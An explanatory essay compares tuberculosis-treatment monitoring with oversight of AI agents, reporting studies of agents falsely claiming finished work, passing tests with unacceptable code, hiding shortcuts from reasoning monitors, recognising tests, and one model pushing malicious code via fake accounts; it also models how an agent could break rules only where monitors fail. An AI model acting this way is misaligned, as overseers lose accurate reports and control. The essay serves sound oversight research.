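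Some of these pairs match better than others. A health worker enters a dose after the patient has taken or missed it, but a person approves an agent's command before it runs. Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work, which has no counterpart in tuberculosis care.

Most of the recent research on agents measures only false all-clears, where the task appears done but isn't. Few studies also count false alarms, where the task is done but the signal is missing or negative.

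### Unfinished work reported as finished

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. The agents had to plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, or look for problems in one of three code repositories. Each set was small enough for the model to take in at once, so every agent could have read everything. The researchers then searched each run's log for lines that occurred in only one file, to see whether any of that file's contents had reached the model.

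| What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| It missed files and disclosed this | 152 | 13% |
| It missed files and did not mention this | 213 | 19% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

Agents gave misleading reports on 622 (80%) of the 774 incomplete reviews. The reports therefore had a specificity of 20%, compared with 61% for patients' calls in 99DOTS. The reports' positive predictive value was at most 37%, because no more than 366 of the 988 reports without a warning could have come from complete reviews. The exact value depends on how often agents described a complete review as incomplete, which the study did not measure.

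The test was lenient, counting a file as opened if the agent read just one line. An agent may have good reasons to skip a file, but it should then mention the omission in its report.

The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The reports also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but did not mention the gap in another 54. An overseer who looked only for false statements would greatly overestimate its reliability.

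Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Agents required to delegate parts of the review to other agents covered more files, but most of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

Agents did much better on small coding jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and agent software on small repositories, each with a right solution and a shortcut that only looked finished. In 12 runs, most combinations never took the shortcut and then claimed the job was done, while OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did so twice. Twelve runs are too few to rule out a serious problem, because an agent that did this 20% of the time would have a 7% chance of not doing it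 in any of them.

The best figures for ordinary use come from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from it and compared each with the record of the session. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. A single such claim was enough for a report to count, even if the work itself was sound, so the 37% is not the share of tasks left unfinished.

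Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment.

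Dealing with such a claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. These averages cover only cases where the user noticed the problem.

Collections of complaints have the same limitation. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), agents misreported their own actions in 10.3% of the failures users described. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of misalignment episodes. Neither figure is the probability that a particular report is false, because users don't complain about false reports they believe.

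Agents' reports of failure seem much more dependable than their reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then checked their final reports against the record. In all nine unsupported reports, the agent claimed to have completed the task. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted failure or only partial completion, though with so few reports the true error rate among them could be over 10%. The pattern resembles the one in India, where a patient admitting a recent missed dose was a much stronger sign of non-adherence than a missing call.

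The unsupported reports in *AgentSWE* were often about something the agent had never tried. In four of the six about newly built agents, the final version of the code, or of the relevant part, had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

### How much a claim of completion adds

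The share of completion claims that are correct depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. *CURA* (2026) ran two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | qwen3.7-plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 of 361 (80.3%) | 113 of 361 (31.3%) |
| Completion claims that were right | 267 of 331 (80.7%) | 96 of 214 (44.9%) |
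| Failed tasks that the agent reported as complete | 64 of 71 (90%) | 118 of 248 (48%) |
| Solved tasks without a completion claim | 23 of 290 (8%) | 17 of 113 (15%) |

The weaker agent's claims of success were more informative than the stronger agent's, even though they were correct less often. *CURA* emphasises this drop in accuracy, from 80.7% of claims to 44.9%. But the stronger agent solved 80.3% of its tasks, so its claims added almost nothing to what an overseer already knew about its success rate. A claim by the weaker agent raised the probability of success from 31% to 45%. That multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, the same factor as a 99DOTS call in India.

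The weaker agent declared failure 142 times and the stronger one never did. *CURA* concludes that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble, but the comparison can't establish that because the agents were built on different models, which may differ in training as well as capability. Among the Claude models that Smyth and colleagues tested, Sonnet 5 disclosed the gap in 17% of its incomplete reviews, Opus 5 in 41% and Fable 5 in 25%, which doesn't suggest a simple decline with capability.

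*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites deliberately altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six text-based agents declared completion in 99% to 100% of these runs, but between 54% and 85% of the runs they declared complete had failed. These failure rates reflect the added difficulty and are a poor guide to ordinary browsing. But if an agent declares completion at the end of every run, an overseer can't use that signal to distinguish success from failure. The video reviews in Shenzhen had the same problem when health workers accepted every clip.

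Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of their runs on the altered websites, and 55% and 58% of those claims, respectively, were wrong. If most of the other runs failed, the absence of a claim could still be a useful warning.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of a database on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, false claims of success accounted for 75.8% of failures. The study also found that AI models asked to judge the runs treated confident language, or a long, complex series of actions, as evidence of success. A second model that reads the agent's report may therefore also wrongly conclude that the task succeeded.

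A second model can do better if it checks the report against the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this, guided by the kinds of false claims they had found earlier. It scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 80% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. It had access to the log in both cases, so giving it specific things to check appears to have helped considerably.

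### Finished work that the agent does not report

Agents sometimes complete a task without reporting it, like a patient who takes a pill and doesn't call. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied embodied agents, which move around an environment and interact with objects, and recorded separately whether they reached the goal and whether they reported it. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, a false-alarm rate of 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this error in four episodes.

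InternVL3.5-38B mostly kept moving around after reaching the goal, and running out of time was not the main reason for the missing reports. Lost phones and weak signals produce most false alarms in tuberculosis care, but a better connection would not fix the missing reports here.

False alarms were less common on the computer tasks in *CURA*, where the two agents did not claim to have completed 8% and 15% of the tasks they solved. Some of these may not be errors, since such benchmarks can include impossible tasks where reporting failure is correct.

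### Logged actions

A log can show whether an agent took a particular action. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents. For two of them, Claude Code and Codex, the logs showed that the agent had run the tests before its final message in all 288 steps examined. An overseer concerned only with whether these two agents ran their tests could have relied on them to do so.

Logs are much weaker evidence that the action achieved its purpose. *AgentSWE* points out that a completed entry in an agent's log of its effects doesn't show that the files ended up in the intended state. In one of the altered browser tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item to an online shop and received a false confirmation set up by the researchers. The agent declared the task finished without checking the order's status. The log would show a request and a confirmation, although the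 return had not gone through.

It can be hard to decide whether an agent's report is false. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports 13 confirmed cases of exaggerated claims of completion. In one, the agent began by saying that both requested functions were implemented, but added that its own tests had failed because a software package was missing. This counted as an exaggeration because of how the message began. Another message was first counted as an exaggeration, but that decision was reversed on rereading because the agent had opened by stating that the functions were not implemented.

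### Tests passed by code that maintainers would reject

Automated tests check the work itself, so they should be harder to satisfy by accident than a check for a completion message. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how well test results predict whether code is acceptable. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that grades solutions by running tests. Four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a human or an AI had written each one.

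Maintainers often reject good work, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates.

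This adjustment is a special case of the correction for errors in the urine test. Dividing by 0.68 allows for good patches that maintainers reject, but assumes they never accept bad ones. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would imply that (34 − 10) / (68 − 10), or 41%, of patches were good. The tests would then be a worse guide than METR's figures suggest.

Some rejected patches worked properly, since maintainers could reject a patch for not meeting the project's style standards as well as for not solving the problem or damaging other code. The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

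A failed test was much stronger evidence. METR had maintainers look at 31 patches that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem, which suggests a false-alarm share of about 4%, although with so few cases it could be as high as 19%.

An overseer should therefore trust test failures more than passes, which is almost the reverse of how to read 99DOTS calls. Most Indian patients who called were taking their pills, but so were most of those who didn't. On SWE-bench Verified, patches that fail the tests are nearly always inadequate, but maintainers would accept only about half of those that pass. Base rates explain part of this contrast, since most of the Indian patients were adherent and many of the AI patches were not good enough to accept.

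Ordinary test suites may raise more false alarms than those in SWE-bench Verified, where people screened out tests that would reject valid solutions. In a discussion of flaws in coding benchmarks, OpenAI explains that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well.

### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Health workers in ASCENT accepted missing doses as taken at about the same rate.

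Most commands are safe, so approval rates would be high even if users checked each one. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't automatically accept everything it proposes.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work, and in each session one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The researchers had changed only the displayed text, so nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

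An approval in this experiment was very weak evidence that a command was safe, because testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Even if they had approved every safe command, an approval would have multiplied the odds of safety by only 1.16. By comparison, a 99DOTS call multiplied the odds of adherence by 1.8.

The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change that replaced most permission prompts with an automated check. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so the results cover only how often they approved unsafe ones.

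The automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and missed six that they had refused. Neither the check nor the testers stopped another 110. Anthropic had tested an earlier version, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary use and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine actions.

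If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then at these error rates the automated check would block about five actions in every 1,000, and only about one in six of those would be dangerous. That is close to the proportion of non-adherent people on the Indian nurse's list. But false alarms do much less harm here, because a blocked agent usually finds another way to proceed.

Evidence from real use also favours the automated check, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

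A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, so many actions run without a human approving them. Users may still be watching. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often. Stepping in when something looks wrong may be a better use of their attention than approving hundreds of routine commands.

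### Reasoning that overseers can read

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer, often another AI model, can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final output. For example, an agent might write that it is going to skip a check, while a log of its actions would just have no entry for that check.

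Monitoring a model's written reasoning has no single error rate, because what the reasoning reveals varies with the model and the behaviour being monitored. A monitor could give a false all-clear if the reasoning left out what mattered, or raise a false alarm if it described a shortcut the model didn't take. Researchers have therefore tracked the conditions that make written reasoning useful, including the model's need to write it down to solve hard problems and its limited ability to control what the reasoning contains.

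In March 2026, OpenAI found encouraging evidence that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their written reasoning when asked to. Larger models controlled it somewhat better, but additional training after the initial stage and longer reasoning both reduced control.

Later results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models solve more problems without written reasoning when initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes in model design have the same effect. It also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and training on text written by other models can both increase models' control over their written reasoning. This makes it harder to rely on the earlier finding that further training reduces control. OpenAI expects written reasoning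 to become a less useful signal as models become more intelligent.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion in December from its own pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's accompanying article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), considers both monitors that read an agent's reasoning and those that review its actions.

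These trends don't show how many false all-clears overseers now receive. OpenAI describes a model's ability to work without written reasoning, or to control that reasoning, as an imperfect proxy for how well monitoring works. A model that can leave something out of its reasoning won't necessarily do so, but if it does, the overseer may have no reason to follow up. When a patient doesn't call 99DOTS, the calendar turns red, but reasoning that omits an important step can look complete.

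## What changes when the monitored party is trained on the signal

A patient who wants to avoid a scolding can phone 99DOTS without taking the pill, but nobody alters the patient's brain after each call, whereas AI developers repeatedly alter a model based on its scores. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends on a proxy signal, such as a passed test, thousands of rounds of training push the model towards whatever behaviour produces that signal, which can include misleading its overseers even if nobody planned it.

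The problem is smaller when developers monitor a finished model and don't train it on the results. They may still use the results to decide which version to release, which can favor versions that only look good on the signal, though less strongly than training does.

### Two ways to spoil a measure

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in writing about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It covers several problems, and two matter most here.

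Selecting on a noisy signal tends to favor agents whose scores overstate their quality. Suppose a developer tests many versions of an agent. Their true quality averages 50 points, and each test score is the true quality plus some luck, which averages zero. If quality and luck vary equally and both follow bell curves, versions that score 80 will have an average true quality of 65, because on average half of their 30-point lead is luck. Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, since 65 is better than 50, but the developer should expect it to score lower on a second test.

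Training can also change the signal without changing the behavior it is meant to measure. Suppose an agent does 60 of 100 coding tasks properly, and its code passes the tests on those 60 and on five others, so 92% of its passes reflect proper work. Further training rewards passes, and the agent learns to write code that just returns the tests' expected answers, which works on 30 of the 35 tasks it used to fail. It now passes 95 tasks but still does only 60 properly, so only 63% of its passes reflect proper work. Running the same tests again won't reveal the problem, because the code will pass them again. The alarms on China's pillboxes may have had a mild effect of this kind, if they increased box openings more than pill-taking.

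*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) measured what happens when agents train on such signals. In one task, the reward depended on reports about a repair. Training raised the reported score almost to its maximum, while the actual state of the repair got worse.

In another task, the reward measured verified output, and training increased the amount of real work. But the agent did some of that work with resources it had no permission to use. An overseer who inspected only the finished product would have approved it, so a direct check of the result can miss violations in how the agent produced it.

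### Penalising violations that the monitor catches

Developers can also penalise rule-breaking, but only when a monitor detects it. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses the incentives of an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. If breaking the rules still earns more reward on average than following them, training can favour treating safety rules as obstacles to get around.

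A larger penalty may not help, as this invented example shows. An agent earns 10 points for each task it completes. It completes half its tasks if it follows the rules and all of them if it breaks them. The monitor catches every violation in a quarter of the tasks and none in the rest, and the agent loses 30 points for each violation caught.

| The agent's behaviour | Average points where the monitor works | Average points elsewhere | Overall average |
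|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rules | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always breaks the rules | −20 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Breaks the rules only where the monitor fails | 5 | 10 | 8.75 |

The penalty removes the gain from constant rule-breaking, but the agent that breaks the rules only where the monitor fails scores highest. Doubling the penalty would not affect this agent, because it never incurs one. Its monitoring record is also as clean as that of the agent that always follows the rules.

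*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that repeated training makes the problem worse, because it removes the violations that people notice while the unnoticed ones keep earning reward. A tuberculosis programme that scolds patients can change them far less than training can change an AI agent.

The argument shows which behaviour the reward favours, but a model doesn't always learn that behaviour. An agent can exploit the gap only if it can tell where the monitor fails. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* acknowledges that if models tend to learn simple behaviour, that would favour always following the rules, since the agent then never has to work out whether anyone would notice. But models can already often recognise when they are being evaluated, and training could make use of that ability.

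*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better training would produce that result, but so would models that cheat mainly where evaluators don't look, and we can't tell which explanation is right from a low rate of detected cheating.

### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

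Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty changed the signal more than the behaviour. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, but it was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

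The model was probably taking more shortcuts by the end. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that reports a 26% increase in solution features associated with shortcuts. According to the passage, the 61% refers to how often shortcut-related terms appeared, not to a number of shortcuts.

If those features are a good guide to actual shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. Someone who read each transcript would have been less misled, because 64% of the shortcuts at the end were still mentioned in the reasoning.

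Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible in this way. There, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so these figures aren't estimates of how often Gemini 4 Argon hides shortcuts. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

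Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar effect in 2025, when they deliberately penalised an agent's reasoning. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that the agent cheated less but did not stop, and that its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating. The penalty therefore helped, but nobody could still use the reasoning to find the remaining cheating.

That is a large loss. In the same research, a monitor that saw only an agent's actions caught 60% of the cases in which the agent ended tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that also read the agent's reasoning caught 95%.

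OpenAI says written reasoning is useful partly because training normally doesn't punish it. A model then gains nothing by leaving a planned shortcut out of its reasoning. Punishing the reasoning can give the model a reason to hide the shortcut, much as scolding patients who report missed doses would make their reports less honest. It is less clear whether ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the outcome, makes reasoning harder to monitor. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier evidence on this question as inconsistent.

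### Unannounced checks that a model can recognise

In India, random timing kept patients from preparing for the urine tests. It is much less effective at hiding a test from an AI model, which can recognise the test from its content. An odd file, an implausible company or a temptation that looks too convenient may be enough to reveal the test.

A security incident at AISI led to the most detailed study of this problem. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) published its investigation in October and reported that no real-world harm resulted.

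Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a specified target, and ran eight models through them several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* gives the full results.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
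|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's later models behaved far better than Mythos 5, but they were also far more likely to write that the exercise might be an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would respect the limits they were given. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the later models are better behaved or only better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

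A good result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. No attempts in 300 runs would normally rule out a rate much above 1% in these scenarios. But if Opus 5.5 recognised the test in 90% of its runs (an invented figure), only 30 runs would show what it does when it doesn't suspect a test, and no attempts in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

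Evaluators can't solve this by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 described it as at least partly an alignment test 45% of the time, though it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs. The question may have suggested the answer, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. It might have been more careful with targets it thought were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously in such cases, because models sometimes make the same claim when it is false. For example, in the July incident, Mythos 5 called the real people it was targeting "personas".

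The researchers replayed that incident after editing the summary Mythos 5 used to keep track of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

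A model's answer about whether an action is harmful is a poor guide to whether it will take the action. Six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said a real person would be harmed. The wording of the question also mattered, as it did with the questions about missed doses in India. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between answer and behaviour.

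Mythos 5's reasoning would also have misled some monitors. When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its responses as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human developers keep such files. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's actions, because the model's reasoning had justified them. Baum argues that rewarding a model for completing tasks can produce such reasoning even if training never scores the reasoning. The AISI team suspects the same cause but doesn't have enough information about the training to confirm it.

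### Copies, logs and reruns

The 650 urine tests in India came from 650 people with different jobs, homes and reasons for missing doses. Repeated runs of one AI model are more like repeated visits to one patient. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. The runs varied but shared a weakness that could appear wherever people use the model for similar work.

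Shared faults make it risky to use one copy of a model to check another. If two independent reviewers each miss 20% of problems, 4% of problems will get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy with exactly the same blind spots, 20% will. Shared faults are easier to correct once somebody finds them, because developers can fix the model for all its users at once, while a health worker has to help each patient separately.

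Agents also leave much fuller records than patients do. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. It then found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases as serious as the four. No tuberculosis programme could check its patients' past behaviour on that scale. But a Claude model did the review, so it may have shared some of the faults it was looking for.

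Researchers can also rerun an agent under changed conditions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five models cheated to pass the test in 88% of the relevant runs, while the two Claude models followed the specification. The researchers then added one sentence saying whether the test or the specification took priority. With that sentence, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

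Reruns are much faster than the 18-month pillbox trial in China, and they change one thing at a time. But a rerun is usually a simulation, and the model may detect that. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay analysis for this reason.

### The patient's stake in the treatment

Patients want to get well whether or not anybody is monitoring them. This is probably a large part of why 88% of the people in the Indian accuracy study had taken their medicine, although many had not called. An AI agent's tendency to do good work comes largely from training, so if that training rewarded the wrong signal, the agent has no separate interest in the result to limit the damage.

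Monitoring can also harm patients' privacy and dignity, for example when a home visit reveals their illness to the neighbours. Overseers can read every step of an agent's work without exposing the agent to gossip, but they still have to protect the people who appear in the logs. AISI and Anthropic allowed only a small number of researchers to see the unredacted transcripts of the July incident.

### Which tuberculosis findings carry over

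Base-rate arithmetic applies to AI agents as much as to patients, but the error rates measured for agents don't stay accurate as long. The 61% specificity of 99DOTS calls may still be roughly right next year if the patients and the phone system stay the same. An AI monitor's error rates can become outdated as soon as developers train the model against that monitor, so they have to be measured again with a check that was not used in the training.

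Findings about the people doing the monitoring carry over best, because people oversee both patients and agents. Health workers cleared missing doses based on a short conversation, and doctors in China often didn't do the follow-up that a patient's record required. Training an agent with reinforcement learning doesn't make its human overseers more attentive or give them more time.

The warning about missing records probably applies to AI agents too. South African patients whose pillboxes produced no usable data dropped out of treatment far more often than the others, and Anthropic's fourth incident was in transcripts that the first search had left out. The causes were different, but in both cases the available records made the situation look better than it was.

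The reassuring findings are harder to apply to AI agents. In India, about four in five people who had not called were taking their pills, and interviewers found little sign of deliberate deception. Those results depend on patients wanting to recover and on phones being unreliable. They are no reason to assume that a missing signal from an agent is harmless, or that an agent trained on a signal will send it only when the work is done.

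## Combining cheap signals with direct checks

A nurse who follows up all 201 patients who did not call 99DOTS will still miss 28 of the 72 who are not taking their pills, because those 28 are among the 396 who called. Similarly, an overseer who inspects an AI agent's work only when a test fails or a log looks suspicious will miss faulty work that passes the tests and leaves normal-looking logs.

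Checking only flagged cases also doesn't show how many problems went unflagged. If the Indian researchers had visited only the patients who hadn't called, they would have counted 44 non-adherent people out of 597 (7.4%) instead of 72 (12.1%), with no sign that the calls had missed the other 28.

### Estimating failures among the cases that look fine

The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged cases too, and then weight each group by its size:

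failure rate = flagged share × failure rate among checked flagged cases + unflagged share × failure rate among checked unflagged cases

For the Indian patients, this gives 0.337 × 0.219 + 0.663 × 0.071, or about 12.1%. The researchers tested everyone, but a random sample from each group would give the same answer on average.

A poor signal makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI models' answers, grouped by the model's stated confidence. Most of the models were overconfident, but the estimates were still right on average because people checked a random sample within each group.

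Leaving out the weights can be badly misleading. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which a scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But doctors biopsy three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cases among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan detects only 57%.

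Something similar can happen with AI systems that search for software flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%). This is good evidence that the model's reports are worth reading, but it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the model missed. To estimate that, someone would have to search a random sample of the code the model didn't flag.

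### How many random checks are enough?

If a share p of the unflagged cases are failures, the chance that n random checks find none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Among the Indian callers, p is 28 out of 396, or 7.1%, so n is 41. A nurse who already had 201 patients to contact could therefore test for the blind spot with about a fifth more checks, though each extra one would have to be a urine test rather than a phone call.

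Under this formula, if 41 random checks of unflagged cases find no failures, the overseer can be fairly confident that the failure rate among those cases is below about 7%, but not that it is zero.

Finding one failure shows that the blind spot exists, but measuring its size takes more checks. In the scan example, five of the 40 patients with normal scans had disease, which gave a corrected detection rate of 57%. If by chance only two had had disease, the rate would have been 77%, and if none had, 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer screening that reported a corrected detection rate of 100% because the researchers had found no missed cases. A single missed case would have reduced the rate to 70%.

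### An example with 10,000 agent tasks

Suppose an AI agent completes 10,000 tasks, monitored by a cheap signal that is as accurate as 99DOTS calls. The signal clears 70% of the tasks done properly and flags 61% of the failures. These rates are only illustrative, since no study has found that they apply to agents.

| | If 12% of tasks fail | If 1% of tasks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 1,200 | 100 |
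| Flagged tasks | 3,372 | 3,031 |
| Failures among flagged tasks | 732 (22%) | 61 (2%) |
| Failures among unflagged tasks | 468 (7.1%) | 39 (0.56%) |
| Average number of random checks to find one unflagged failure | 14 | 179 |
| Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one | 41 | 534 |

The second agent fails a twelfth as often as the first, but the overseer's list of flagged tasks is only 10% shorter because nearly all the flags are false alarms. Reviewers who open 50 flagged tasks to find one failure may well start clearing them without looking. Failures among the unflagged tasks are also much harder to find. Improving the agent therefore makes checks of both flagged and unflagged tasks less likely to find a failure, even though the remaining failures could be serious.

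The signal could easily be worse. If its specificity were 20%, like that of agents' reports on their file reviews, it would miss 960 of the 1,200 failures in the first column.

Random checks are far better for estimating the number of hidden failures than for finding them. Suppose the overseer of the first agent checks 300 unflagged tasks at random and finds 21 failures. That implies about 460 failures among all 6,628 unflagged tasks, with a plausible range of roughly 300 to 700, but the overseer has found only 21 of them. If 460 is too many, the overseer can find a better signal, check far more of the work or stop using the agent for these tasks.

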